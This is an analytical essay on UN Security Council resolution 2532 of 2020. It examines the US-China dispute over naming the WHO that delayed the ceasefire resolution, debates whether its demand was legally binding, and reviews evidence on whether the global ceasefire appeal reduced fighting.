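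### A dispute about blame

The United States and China were fighting over responsibility for the pandemic before either made an issue of the WHO. In March a State Department official told Fox News that China had been "more interested in saving face than saving lives". World Politics Review's *As COVID-19 Runs Rampant, the U.N. Security Council Must Act* (2020) quotes an email to UN missions in which China accused the United States of "politicizing the outbreak and blaming China". At the Council's meeting on 9 April, Craft called for accurate, science-based analysis of the virus's origins, and Zhang answered that members should reject "stigmatization and politicization", according to Rappler.

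After both sides agreed to write "COVID-19", they still disagreed about whose fault the pandemic was. That argument naturally carried over to the WHO, because Trump had accused the agency of covering for China. The two governments were therefore partly arguing about each other when they argued about the WHO.

In late April the Americans offered to drop the transparency language if the text left out the WHO. If they had cared only about blame, they would have kept the criticism and accepted a mention of the WHO. The offer makes more sense if by then they were mainly worried about what they would have to endorse. China acted similarly in May, when it agreed not to name the agency but refused a text that didn't refer to it at all. Each government seems to have wanted, at a minimum, to avoid agreeing to something the other could quote against it.

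The June compromise also suggests this. Washington had refused the May phrase about health agencies, though it contained no praise for them. It then accepted a reference to resolution 74/270, which seems more favorable to the WHO because it praises the agency and calls on countries to apply its guidelines.

There is a respectable legal reason for that choice. With the May phrase, the Council itself would have called for support for the agencies, while "considered" records only that members had looked at another body's resolution. The simpler reason is that the June wording hid the WHO better, since journalists had recognised it at once in the May phrase. Timing may have helped too, because Trump had announced the American exit by then and an indirect reference could no longer prejudge his decision. Pavone notes that the United States officially announced its intention to withdraw on 6 July,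 five days after the Council adopted the resolution, so the vote plainly didn't mean that it had changed its mind about the agency.

Naming the agency mattered to the argument over who was responsible for the pandemic, though it had no bearing on whether anyone stopped shooting. A unanimous Council resolution is useful evidence in such an argument, particularly when the other side has voted for it.

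### How two vetoes can block a text that everyone accepts

Suppose two versions of a ceasefire resolution differ only in whether they name the WHO, and all fifteen Council members would rather have either version than no resolution. A body that decides by majority would vote on whether to include the name, and the losing side would accept the result. In the Council, the United States can veto the version with the name and China can veto the version without it, so neither version passes until one of the two countries gives way.

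Two governments can both want a resolution and still block it for months when each has a reason to wait for the other to give in. The one that holds out longer gets both the ceasefire and its preferred wording. Public statements make both sides more stubborn, because a government that has told its citizens that the WHO is corrupt, or indispensable, will look weak if it then votes the other way. In 2020 the two governments also had little reason to hurry, because they faced no deadline and any harm from the delay fell mainly on people in war zones.

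Mediators can escape this kind of deadlock by finding a third wording that neither side has to describe as a defeat, as France and Tunisia eventually did. Gowan reports that in early May some members wanted to call a vote to find out whether the threats were real, but France and Tunisia declined. One diplomat told him that the whole process was "trivial", because the two powers cared more about attacking each other and nobody else felt strongly enough about the resolution to challenge them. In Gowan's view, everyone could support a ceasefire in theory, but it was "not anyone's overwhelming priority".

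With hindsight, calling a vote looks like the better risk, though the penholders had reasons for caution. A veto would have killed their draft and committed the vetoing government more firmly to its position, and in mid-May they still expected to find a compromise soon. But if the United States had vetoed the text on health agencies, only the short draft would have been left, and China would have found it harder to refuse. Instead, the Council waited another 54 days after the United States broke silence.

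Pavone suggests that the United States had no power to block the resolution. He argues that the veto applies to the Council's decisions but not its recommendations, so the drafters could have insisted on at least a nuanced reference to the WHO. This is hard to accept, because Article 27 of the Charter, which provides for the veto, expressly covers decisions under Chapter VI, and those are mostly recommendations. In April 2024 the United States vetoed a draft that would only have recommended admitting Palestine to the UN. France and Tunisia were right to treat the veto threats as real. Pavone is more convincing when he attributes the delay to "national egoism" working through the Council's voting rules.

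### Faster responses in 2001 and 2014

The Council can move quickly when its permanent members want it to. On 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on the United States, it adopted resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence. Seventeen days after the attacks, it ordered every country to freeze terrorists' funds in resolution 1373, a far more demanding step than endorsing a ceasefire appeal.

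The Ebola outbreak of 2014 is a closer comparison. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August that year, and the Council adopted resolution 2177 on 18 September, 41 days later. The Council took 153 days from the COVID-19 declaration of 30 January 2020, almost four times as long. The 100-day figure makes the delay look shorter because it counts from a later date.

The Security Council took about six months to adopt a resolution on both Ebola and COVID-19, counting from when the world first learned of each outbreak. The WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in late March 2014, nearly six months before resolution 2177. Chinese authorities told the WHO about the cluster of cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, according to Congressional Research Service's *Novel Coronavirus 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), six months before resolution 2532. USIP, the US Institute of Peace, contrasts the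 delay in 2020 with the US-led coalition that "swiftly" secured the Ebola resolution. Ebola was spreading more slowly and in fewer countries, so the Council had less cause for alarm in the early months, but the similar timing still suggests that the Council is not usually quick to respond to disease and that COVID-19 was less of an exception than USIP implies.

USIP, Gowan and Pavone all attribute much of the difference between 2014 and 2020 to American leadership. In 2014 the United States promoted the resolution and coordinated much of the response on the ground, with Chinese cooperation. In 2020, Gowan writes, the United States "sat on the sidelines" and China did not take its place, so there was no global effort for the Council to support.

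American leadership is probably not enough by itself. In March 2020 the United States pressed the Council for a text that would record the virus's Chinese origin, and it failed because China could veto that text. American leadership worked in 2001 and 2014 on issues where the other veto holders had nothing to defend. The attackers in 2001 were a terrorist group, and nobody at the Council held another permanent member responsible for Ebola in 2014.

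The Council also had a clearer job in the earlier crises. In 2014 the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with logistics, and the Council could urge governments to send more money and staff. The lack of such options probably slowed the first weeks of the COVID-19 talks. It can't explain the delay in May and June, because by then Guterres's request was clear and the members had agreed on nearly all of their response.

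Three crises are too few to separate these causes confidently, especially because in both fast responses the United States led and no permanent member was blamed for the crisis. A better test would be a crisis in which one permanent member led the response while blaming another for the harm. The United States came close to doing this in March 2020, and the talks among the permanent members stalled.

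## What did resolution 2532 say, and did it bind anyone?

In resolution 2532, the Security Council demanded an end to fighting in the wars on its agenda and called on the parties to every armed conflict to pause for at least 90 days so that aid could get through. The resolution probably did not legally bind any of those parties. The only person it clearly obliged to act was Guterres, who had asked for the Council's support.

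The resolution opens with eleven paragraphs of preamble, which give the Council's reasons. The Council then acts in eight numbered paragraphs, called operative paragraphs.

### The operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1 the Council "demands a general and immediate cessation of hostilities" in every situation on its agenda, and backs the work of Guterres and his envoys to bring that about. The paragraph names no parties and sets no end date.

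In paragraph 2 the Council "calls upon" all parties to armed conflicts to begin a "durable humanitarian pause" at once, so that impartial aid organisations can deliver relief safely and medical evacuations can take place. The Council asked for a pause of at least 90 days, so a party that stopped fighting on 1 July could have resumed on 29 September and still have complied.

The Council used the stronger verb, "demands", for the smaller set of wars. Both paragraphs applied to wars on its agenda, which is slightly odd because a party that has ceased hostilities has no need to pause them. The overlap makes sense if the drafters saw the pause as a fallback for parties that would not agree to stop indefinitely.

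Much of this language came from resolution 2401 of February 2018, in which the Council demanded a durable humanitarian pause in Syria of at least 30 consecutive days, for nearly the same purposes. The April draft of the COVID-19 resolution also specified 30 days. The Syrian resolution contradicts Pavone's claim that the Council had never requested a humanitarian pause before resolution 2532. In 2020 the Council asked for a pause everywhere for the first time, but it used a softer verb than "demand."

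Paragraph 3 exempts operations against certain terrorist groups from both the ceasefire and the pause.

Paragraphs 4 to 6 contain requests to the Secretary-General:

- He should help ensure that the relevant parts of the UN system speed up their response to the pandemic, especially in countries in need.
- He should update the Council on the UN's work against COVID-19 in countries with wars or humanitarian crises, and on how the virus was affecting peacekeeping and political missions.
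- He should instruct peacekeepers to help host governments contain the virus, within their existing mandates and means, above all by easing access for aid workers.

In paragraph 6, the Council also asks the Secretary-General and UN member states to protect the health of UN staff in the field. The resolution's "requests" to the Secretary-General were in effect instructions, because Article 98 of the Charter says he "shall perform" the functions that the Council entrusts to him.

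In paragraph 7 the Council acknowledges the role of women in the response and the heavy burden of the pandemic on women, children, refugees and other groups. It calls for "concrete actions" to reduce that burden but doesn't say who should take them. In paragraph 8 it "decides to remain seized of the matter", which means the subject stays on its list of open business. No other operative paragraph begins with "decides", the verb that most clearly marks a binding measure.

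### Which wars the demand covered

Paragraph 1 applied only to situations on the Council's agenda, the list of matters before it. In mid-2020 these included the wars in Syria, Yemen, Libya, Afghanistan, South Sudan, Somalia, Mali, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These were most of the deadliest conflicts of the time, so the limit was less restrictive than it may sound.

The Council's agenda still left out some long wars. The communist insurgency in the Philippines and the separatist conflict in southern Thailand had never been on it. The fighting in Cameroon's English-speaking regions had no item of its own, though members sometimes raised it when they discussed Central Africa. Governments tend to resist Council attention to rebellions at home, which they regard as their own affair. Only paragraph 2's call for a pause applied to the fighters in these wars.

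The list is also a poor guide to how much the Council cares about a conflict. The dispute between India and Pakistan has been listed since 1948, although the Council rarely discusses it. The drafters did not specify which wars they meant, so anyone who wanted to know whether the demand applied had to work it out from the Council's records.

### The exemption for listed groups

The exemption in paragraph 3 names the Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL), Al-Qaida and Al-Nusra Front, an armed group that began as Al-Qaida's branch in Syria. It also covers everyone "associated with" Al-Qaida or ISIL, and other terrorist groups that the Council has designated. The April talks had shown that Russia and the United States would not accept a general ceasefire without an exemption like this.

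A government could not rely on paragraph 3 just because a group was on its own terrorist list. Turkey, for example, could not rely on it for operations against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, because the Council had never designated that group. In Afghanistan, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the Taliban counted as a designated terrorist group, because the Council had sanctions on them but had separated these from its Al-Qaida sanctions in 2011.

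The wording gave more leeway to governments already fighting a listed group. "Associated with" is a loose test, and the grammar leaves it unclear whether the Council must have designated the associates too. The resolution also assigns nobody to check whether a particular air strike was aimed at an exempt target. A government could therefore keep fighting where listed and unlisted groups were mixed together and describe all of it as counter-terrorism.

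Resolution 2401, on Syria, had already contained an almost identical exemption. After its adoption, the Syrian government and Russia continued their assault on Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, citing the presence of Al-Nusra fighters among the rebels. In 2020 they could make the same argument about Idlib, in north-western Syria, where Al-Nusra's successor was the dominant armed group and lived alongside other rebels and millions of civilians.

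Read literally, the exemption also covered only operations against the listed groups, so the demand to stop fighting still applied to the groups' own attacks. The groups had little reason to comply, since the Council had expressly exempted attacks on them.

### Was the demand legally binding?

Paragraph 1 binds UN member states only if it contains a decision rather than a recommendation. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that this should be judged from the words of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help. The Court also held that a decision can bind states even if the Council takes it outside Chapter VII.

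The wording of resolution 2532 partly fits Chapter VI of the UN Charter and partly fits Chapter VII. In the last paragraph of the preamble, the Council considers the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", a phrase from Article 33 in Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 then allows it to call for "provisional measures", temporary steps that stop a situation from getting worse. The usual example is a ceasefire, and paragraph 1 looks very much like a provisional measure of this kind.

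Pavone reads the resolution as a recommendation under Article 36, in Chapter VI. He relies on the preamble and on the verbs "demands" and "calls upon", which he thinks plainly show a recommendation.

Negri thinks the demand, which is in the operative part, falls "squarely" within Article 40, while the preamble is closer to Chapter VI. She argues that when the two parts of a resolution diverge like this, lawyers should classify it by its operative paragraphs, because they matter most. That would put the demand in Chapter VII.

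In *Some thoughts in the aftermath of Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020)*, the international lawyer Arcari (2020) considered why the Council chose the milder phrase. According to Negri, he thought the Council either wanted to reach consensus or deliberately chose a preventive approach modelled on Chapter VI. Given how the talks went, the first seems more likely, though both could be true. The European law site Jean Monnet Saar calls the preamble a "lukewarm hint" at Article 39.

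The Council could also make a binding demand without using Chapter VII. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, argues that the Council's primary responsibility for international peace and security under Article 24(1) brings implied powers, because the list of specific powers in Article 24(2) is not complete, and the Court accepted as much in the Namibia opinion. The Council could then issue binding orders about a danger that falls short of a "threat to the peace", though it could not impose sanctions or authorise force. She expects the meaning of "international peace and security" to widen as new dangers appear, including technological ones. She says it is "possible though unclear" that the measures in resolution 2532 bind.

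The Council's past practice is evidence against part of each of the first two readings. The textbook *The UN Security Council and International Law* reviews that practice in its chapter *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*. The Council demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq in 1987 and Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait in 1990. It cited Article 40 both times, and Council members treated both demands as binding. So Pavone can't infer from the word "demands" that the Council was only making a recommendation.

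A bigger problem for Negri's reading is that the Council never made the finding that Article 40 seems to require. The textbook chapter concludes that the Council should use Article 40 only after determining under Article 39 that a threat or breach exists. The Charter's drafters intended that order, and the Council has mostly followed it. Possible exceptions include its demands for ceasefires in the 1965 war between India and Pakistan and in the Six-Day War of 1967, which did not use the terms of Article 39. The chapter suggests that the finding may have been implicit in those cases, or that the demands belonged to Chapter VI.

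Resolution 2532 is harder to read as an implicit finding of a threat to the peace than the Council's 1967 wording, which mentioned only a "menacing situation" and so left room for interpretation. In 2020 the Council stated how serious it thought the danger was, using the Charter's milder formula.

One could defend Negri by arguing that the new demand rested on the Council's earlier findings of a threat in many of the wars on its agenda. This is a decent argument for some of the wars, but the Council did not recall any earlier finding in resolution 2532, although it had done so in its 2018 resolution on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

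That leaves Pobjie's argument, which doesn't require a finding of a threat. It shows that the Council could have issued an order, and the Court's test can then be used to judge whether it did. The verb in paragraph 1 suggests that it did, but most of the other evidence suggests that it didn't. The Council invoked no Charter article, and its members spent the talks arguing about the WHO, transparency and sanctions rather than about whether armies would have a legal duty to stop fighting. The UN's own summary, *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal* (2020), describes the resolution as an expression of support for Guterres's appeal.

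The best evidence that the resolution was binding is its exemption from the ceasefire. Governments bargained for that exemption, and they would hardly have needed it if they thought the demand for a ceasefire meant nothing. But a government might want to avoid the embarrassment of defying a demand it voted for, even if the demand has no legal force.

On balance, the text best supports Pavone's conclusion that paragraph 1 is a recommendation, though the preamble supports it much better than the verb "demands" does. The call for a pause in paragraph 2 is more clearly a recommendation, because "calls upon" is hard to read as an order right after a paragraph that begins with "demands". The Council has occasionally used "calls upon" in a binding way, however, and in 1966 it even authorised force with that phrase.

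### Would a binding demand have been better?

Pavone calls the resolution a missed opportunity. He thinks the Council should have declared the pandemic a threat to the peace, ordered the ceasefire under Article 40 and warned that anyone who ignored it might face tougher measures, possibly including sanctions.

He also concedes that Chapter VI may be the most logical choice for an "immaterial threat" such as a disease. Pobjie makes the related point that newer dangers often have no identifiable culprit for the Council to coerce. This is true of a virus, but the Council can usually find out which army is still shelling a town despite a ceasefire.

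Still, making the resolution binding would have had a limited effect. The duty to carry out Council decisions falls on UN member states, and many of the fighters in these wars belonged to armed groups. The Council already had sanctions in place in several of the conflicts and could have added names to them without a new ceasefire order. The textbook chapter makes a similar point about Article 40, which requires the Council to take account of any failure to comply. The Council's other powers make that clause legally redundant, but it has political value because it helps to justify acting against a party that has refused.

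Any such action would have needed another agreement among the permanent members, who had taken 100 days to agree on a text with no penalties in it. The resolution was weak, but there is little sign that the Council could have passed a stronger one.

### How the wording differs from the Ebola resolutions

The Council had two recent models in resolution 2177 (2014), on Ebola in West Africa, and resolution 2439 (2018), on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

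| | 2177 (2014) | 2439 (2018) | 2532 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | The outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | The situation in the country, rather than Ebola itself, is the threat | The pandemic is "likely to endanger" peace and security |
| The WHO | Recognises its leading role; urges states to follow its temporary recommendations | Stresses the need for a response that the WHO coordinates | Does not name it; gives the UN a "key coordinating role" |
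| Data reporting | Recalls states' commitments under the International Health Regulations | Encourages more transparent and accurate reporting | Nothing |
| Fighting | No ceasefire call | Calls for all armed groups to stop at once | Demands a ceasefire in all situations on the agenda |
| Enforcement | No sanctions or force | Commends the support of peacekeepers already in the country | No sanctions or force; asks peacekeepers to help within existing mandates |

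Pavone thinks the most striking difference is that the Council called Ebola a "threat to international peace and security" in 2014 but did not say the same of COVID-19. The legal difference is smaller than the wording suggests. Pobjie notes that this phrase is not quite the "threat to the peace" of Article 39, although the Council itself has often mixed the two up. Negri adds that none of these resolutions specified which article the Council was acting under. Pavone also notes that resolution 2177, the Ebola resolution, contained no coercive measures.

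The two resolutions differ more in their practical content. In 2014 the Council called on governments to lift travel and border restrictions, help deliver supplies and staff, and provide medical teams. Security Council Report's *Possible implications of COVID-19 on International Peace and Security* (2020) notes the Council's concern at the time about the effects of trade and travel restrictions. The 2020 resolution contains no comparable advice to governments. A call to open borders would have been awkward for Council members that had closed their own, whereas in 2014 it had mostly concerned other governments' policies towards a few West African countries.

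Other parts of resolution 2532 reuse language from earlier Council resolutions. The preamble's point that violence can worsen a pandemic echoes the Council's 2000 resolution on HIV/AIDS, which *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics* quotes. The warning that a disease could reverse peacebuilding gains and the phrase "unprecedented extent" both come from resolution 2177.

Resolution 2439 is the closest model, because it also dealt with both an outbreak and a ceasefire. It supported WHO coordination and asked for more transparent reporting, the two points on which China and the United States disagreed in 2020, when China wanted the WHO mentioned and the United States wanted transparency. The Council had adopted it unanimously, so the Trump administration had voted to put the WHO in charge of coordination and China had voted to encourage openness about data. France and Tunisia could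 have cited it as a text both countries had already accepted, but by 2020 mentioning the WHO or transparency had become a way to assign blame.

### What the compromise cost

The final text mentions neither the WHO nor transparency. China welcomed its indirect reference to the WHO through General Assembly resolution 74/270 and, in a statement on the vote quoted by Negri, described that resolution as full recognition of the central role of the UN and the WHO. Pavone regrets the omission of the WHO but also sees an advantage in it, because the WHO could manage the health response while the Council dealt with the disease's effects on wars, without either intruding on the other's work.

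Explicit sanctions waivers went too, and remain only by implication among the "efforts and measures" of Guterres that the Council recognised.

The most damaging gap for a ceasefire, though it had caused much less argument, was that the Council made no arrangement for dealing with parties that kept fighting. Negri notes that it didn't threaten states or armed groups with any measures, though it had done so in other ceasefire resolutions. Pavone says that paragraph 5 created a formal mechanism for monitoring the ceasefire, but in it the Council requested updates only on the UN's response to the pandemic and the condition of its missions, not on who had stopped shooting, and set no dates for them. In its 2018 resolution on Syria, by contrast, the Council had asked for a report on the parties' compliance within fifteen days.

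The resolution was the Council's first call for a global ceasefire in response to a health emergency, and the International Crisis Group described it as "hugely ambitious on paper". USIP thought it gave mediators an urgent reason to ask for something achievable, a temporary halt to offensives. The text was useful for this even though it was non-binding, because a mediator can cite a unanimous Council without having to prove that anyone is legally bound.

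The reporting duty may have been worth more. Negri considers it the most promising part of the resolution, and quotes the Crisis Group's suggestion that Guterres interpret it broadly and use his updates to warn the Council of crises the virus might cause. UN officials did part of this fairly soon. The United Nations' *Weakest, Most Fragile States Will Be Those Worst Affected by COVID-19* records that Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, briefed members on the resolution's implementation on 9 September 2020. He and the UN's peacekeeping officials warned that the pandemic could erode peace and push more countries onto the Council's agenda.

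## Did the ceasefire call reduce fighting, and did the delay matter?

A burst of ceasefire announcements followed Guterres's appeal in March 2020, but there is little evidence that the appeal reduced fighting anywhere for more than a few weeks. The Council's resolution in July had even less visible effect. The harm from the 100-day delay is harder to judge because there is no way to know what an April resolution would have done. An earlier resolution might have helped a few truces last longer, but most warring parties had ignored the appeal from the start.

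### Who answered the appeal

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) logs reports of violent incidents around the world. On 13 May, seven weeks after the appeal, it published *Call Unanswered* (2020), a review of responses in the 43 countries with at least 50 recorded events of organised violence that year. In 10 of these countries, at least one government or armed group had welcomed the call, declared a ceasefire of its own or agreed one with an enemy. In Libya and Thailand, fighters took similar steps but not in answer to Guterres. In the other 31 countries no warring party responded, and violence increased in several of them, including Mexico, Iraq, Mozambique and Brazil.

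ACLED's count of 10 countries includes some very weak responses. Ukraine's president only welcomed the call. The Taliban in Afghanistan said they were prepared to stop fighting in places they already controlled, if the virus reached those places. The count also leaves out Angola, Nigeria and South Sudan, where *Pandemic Pauses* (Wise, Badanjak and colleagues, 2021) recorded ceasefires. Adding those three would not change the general result.

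ACLED then checked whether fighting fell after each announcement. Where it did, there was often another explanation. Taliban violence was fairly low in April, but it had started to fall before the outbreak, in the run-up to the group's February agreement with the United States. In Cameroon, one small separatist group declared a two-week ceasefire when violence in the region was already falling. Ceasefire violations in Ukraine dropped in the week of a prisoner exchange and rose afterwards.

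Thailand had a more striking lull. ACLED recorded no separatist violence there from 20 March to 29 April. But the lull began two weeks before the main rebel group announced that it would cease activity, and the group's announcement didn't mention the UN.

### Colombia, the Philippines, Yemen and Libya

Colombia offers the best evidence that an announcement changed what fighters did. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a left-wing rebel group, promised on 29 March to stop its attacks throughout April, while reserving the right to defend itself. ACLED recorded only one violent event involving the ELN that month, a battle with a rival armed group. Domestic politics may have helped, since the government had just appointed two former ELN members as peace mediators.

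The ELN wanted extensive political talks in return for extending its ceasefire, and the government would not offer them, according to International Crisis Group's *What’s Happened to the UN Secretary-General’s COVID-19 Ceasefire Call?* (2020). USIP reports that the ELN then escalated its attacks, while Wise and colleagues note that it replaced the ceasefire with a promise not to strike first, which was very similar in substance. These accounts may both be right if the ELN made the promise and then broke it.

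In the Philippines, both sides declared ceasefires. The government suspended operations against communist rebels on 18 March, five days before Guterres's appeal, so ACLED shouldn't have counted this as a response to him. The rebels followed within about a week, after the appeal. Fighting fell in the week of 22 March, then rose above its earlier level and reached its highest point of the year so far in the week of 19 April.

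Crisis Group partly blames the lack of practical arrangements. The two sides had no agreed terms and no way of coordinating, so soldiers and rebels ran into each other by accident and fought. Each side then accused the other of violations. The government let its ceasefire lapse in mid-April, and the rebels ended theirs at the end of the month.

In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition began a two-week ceasefire on 9 April and later extended it. The Houthis, the rebel movement it was fighting, refused to join unless the coalition lifted its blockade. The UN had already been working on a fuller plan that included confidence-building steps by both sides, but the Saudi offer contained none of those steps. Crisis Group said the offer "looked like a bit of a sham" to the Houthis. Violence involving coalition forces fell slightly in the first week but rose in the week of the extension. The Yemen Data Project,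 a monitoring group, counted hundreds of air strikes during the declared truce.

Libya's two main warring parties welcomed international calls for a humanitarian truce on 18 and 21 March, again before Guterres's appeal. ACLED found that fighting levelled off that week and then rose steadily, as reports of attacks on hospitals increased. Its researchers took this as a sign that welcoming a ceasefire can be an easy public relations move. The episode may even have done harm, since ScienceNorway cites Libya as a case where a coronavirus ceasefire moved the sides further apart.

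In these four wars, parties were willing to announce a pause but could not agree on what would happen next. A general appeal could encourage such announcements, but it couldn't offer the ELN political talks or lift the blockade of Yemen. Lockdowns had also stranded many of the mediators who might have helped negotiate such terms.

### More announcements than usual

The University of Edinburgh, USIP, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and other organisations built a tracker to follow ceasefires during the pandemic. Using it, Wise and colleagues counted 25 ceasefires in 17 countries between March 2020 and March 2021. Only six were agreements between two or more parties, and the other 19 were one-sided declarations. About half mentioned COVID-19, and very few included detailed arrangements for helping aid workers or fighting the disease. Declarations with an end date usually ran for 14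 to 30 days.

Armed groups responded more often than governments. Wise and colleagues suggest that many wanted recognition, because answering the UN let a little-known rebel group present itself as a legitimate political actor. In Cameroon, some separatists asked the UN to recognise their conflict when they responded. Other groups may have wanted to test their opponents' intentions, or to get out of a war they were losing. Groups could declare a ceasefire without giving up much, since hardly anyone was checking whether fighters kept to it.

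None of this shows that ceasefires were unusually common in 2020. Wise and colleagues say they couldn't tell, because no comparable record existed for earlier years. Some of that spring's announcements were also renewals that were due anyway. A Sudanese rebel group, for instance, extended an expiring ceasefire without mentioning the virus.

Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Costs and Cover*, partly filled this gap with a dataset of all ceasefires in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2020. They compared each pair of opponents with the same pair at other times, rather than with other wars (a method called "dyad fixed effects"). Peace Science Digest's summary, *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires*, reports that they found a significant increase in ceasefires in the month of Guterres's appeal.

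Clayton and colleagues explain such increases partly by "political cover". Leaders who stop fighting may look weak to supporters, and an outside event such as mediation gives them an excuse. The UN appeal fits this idea well. But the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in the same month, so monthly data can't easily separate the effects of Guterres's appeal and the disease. Clayton and colleagues also counted declarations whether or not violence fell afterwards.

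The appeal therefore probably increased the number of ceasefire announcements. But in a 2020 policy brief, PRIO found no significant shift in global levels of violence. It also found that opponents had mostly failed to reciprocate one-sided ceasefires.

### Fewer people died in wars in 2020

The most hopeful figures come from Davis's *Tracking armed conflicts and peace processes*, a chapter section in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Using ACLED data, he reports that recorded conflict deaths fell about 18 per cent, from 148,213 in 2019 to 120,871 in 2020.

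| Region | Deaths in 2019 | Deaths in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 20,150 | 17,349 | −2,801 |
| Asia and Oceania | 48,715 | 25,785 | −22,930 |
| Europe | 480 | 7,304 | +6,824 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 52,805 | 33,683 | −19,122 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 26,063 | 36,750 | +10,687 |
| World | 148,213 | 120,871 | −27,342 |

The appeal is a poor explanation for this decline. Recorded deaths had also fallen by 26,221 between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the appeal. The drop in 2020 was only about 1,100 larger.

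Afghanistan had the year's largest fall in deaths. Deaths there roughly halved, to about 21,000, a drop equal to about three-quarters of the net global decline. But Guterres's appeal had plainly failed there. The Taliban had refused a general ceasefire, apart from three-day truces for religious holidays, and had already reduced their attacks before he spoke.

In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, conflict deaths rose by about 41 per cent from 2019. Davis reports that 18 of the region's 20 armed conflicts were deadlier in 2020. One was the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which broke out late in the year. Wise and colleagues think Ethiopia's decision to postpone elections during the pandemic helped cause the war. This was one of the dangers Guterres had described to the Council in April.

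The type of violence also changed. Deaths from explosions and other remote attacks, such as air strikes and shelling, fell by half, while deaths from violence against civilians rose by 2 per cent. Davis cites a separate estimate that explosive weapons harmed 58 per cent fewer civilians between April and July 2020 than in the same months of 2019. The timing fits the appeal, but a truce that had begun in Idlib, in north-western Syria, on 5 March probably explains part of the fall.

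*The COVID-19 pandemic and war*, a 2021 article that also draws on ACLED, is more optimistic. It cites some evidence that the pandemic made certain conflicts less intense and puts the fall in deaths at more than a fifth. ACLED revises its counts as new information comes in, which may explain the difference from Davis's 18 per cent. Davis warns that fatality figures are unreliable. He concludes that the decline mostly continued an earlier trend and reflected events in particular wars, and that the appeal had "minimal impact".

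### Did the disease change the fighting?

Guterres hoped a common danger would make enemies stop fighting. Researchers can test part of that idea by comparing countries the virus reached early with those it reached late.

Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, did this with weekly data from January 2018 to the end of April 2020. The raw number of battles worldwide fell almost continuously as the virus spread. To find out whether the virus was the cause, they used a difference-in-differences model, which in simplified form is:

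$$\text{battles}_{iw} = \alpha_{iy} + \gamma_w + \beta T_{iw} + \varepsilon_{iw}$$

Here *i* is a country, *w* a week and *y* a year. α is each country's usual level of fighting in that year, γ is the effect of anything that affected all countries in the same week, and ε is what remains unexplained. *T* changes from 0 to 1 in the week of a country's first COVID-19 case and stays there. β, the number of interest, is the change in weekly battles after the switch. Mehrl and Thurner also ran the model with *T* switching in the week of a country's first stay-at-home order.

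Both estimates of the global effect were close to zero. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 2.94 fewer to 1.90 more battles a week per country after the first case, and from 3.02 fewer to 7.23 more after a lockdown. These intervals are too wide to rule out a real effect. ACLED recorded about 870 battles a week worldwide in 2019, so a drop of 2.94 in each of 100 countries would have cut the total by about a third.

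Battles decreased in Southeast Asia, Europe and the Caucasus after the first COVID-19 cases, but lockdowns in the Middle East led to an estimated 20 more battles a week per country. Mehrl and Thurner caution that the decreases may only reflect less reporting by journalists under lockdown.

Their model can't measure the effect of Guterres's appeal. He addressed the whole world on one day, so γ would include any effect common to all countries, along with everything else that changed in those weeks. No study of this kind could avoid this problem, because the appeal reached every war and left none for comparison.

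Lockdowns could also reduce violence without any ceasefire. *Locking Down Violence* (Brancati, Birnir and Idlbi, 2023) found that lockdowns reduced attacks by the Islamic State group, particularly in heavily populated areas and places where it had no established bases, according to a summary by Cambridge University Press. Nobody expected the group to heed the UN's appeal, but anyone who simply compared violence before and after 23 March might have credited the appeal with the decrease.

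This need not contradict the increase in Middle Eastern battles that Mehrl and Thurner found, since one group can attack less while others fight more. But scholars haven't settled whether the overall effect was more conflict or less. *When Covid‐19 meets conflict*, a review of the research, reports that the early studies seemed to point to a rise in conflict, but that the link was hard to establish. *Exploring the worldwide impact of COVID-19 on conflict risk under climate change* notes that most existing work was descriptive, with only a few limited statistical analyses.

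International Crisis Group's *The World's Conflicts Didn't Take a Pandemic Break* (2023) concluded that studies had found little correlation between the spread of COVID-19 and patterns in conflict. The disease did not kill or disable enough fighters to stop armies from operating. In some war zones, other illnesses were more alarming. Yemen recorded more than 200,000 cases of cholera in 2020 alone, compared with a total of about 12,000 recorded cases of COVID-19, though that count is surely far too low.

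By September 2020, USIP's *Searching for COVID-19 Ceasefires* had similarly concluded that a pandemic on its own was unlikely to change parties' reasons for accepting or refusing a ceasefire, so mediators would still have to address what each side expected to gain or lose. Nobody could be sure of this in March 2020, when, as Crisis Group recalls, it seemed possible that the virus would shock some combatants into stopping.

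### The 90 days after the resolution

The pause the Council requested was due to last until at least 28 September. On 2 July, Guterres welcomed the support of nearly 180 countries and more than 20 armed groups for his ceasefire appeal but acknowledged that concrete action had not followed (Rater, 2020, *UN adopts resolution calling for pandemic-related halt to conflicts*).

Davis lists 29 ceasefires declared in 2020 from the Edinburgh tracker and marks 17 of them as related to the UN's call or to COVID-19. Fighters had announced those 17 by 4 June, nearly four weeks before the Council voted, and he marks none of the later ceasefires as related to either.

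Three new ceasefires fall within the 90 days. In Ukraine, negotiators agreed to a ceasefire on 22 July after long mediation by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Wise and colleagues note that the agreement did not mention the virus. The Taliban declared a three-day ceasefire for Eid al-Adha, as they had for Eid in earlier years. The UN-recognised government in Libya declared a ceasefire on 21 August. A Sudanese rebel group also extended its existing ceasefire.

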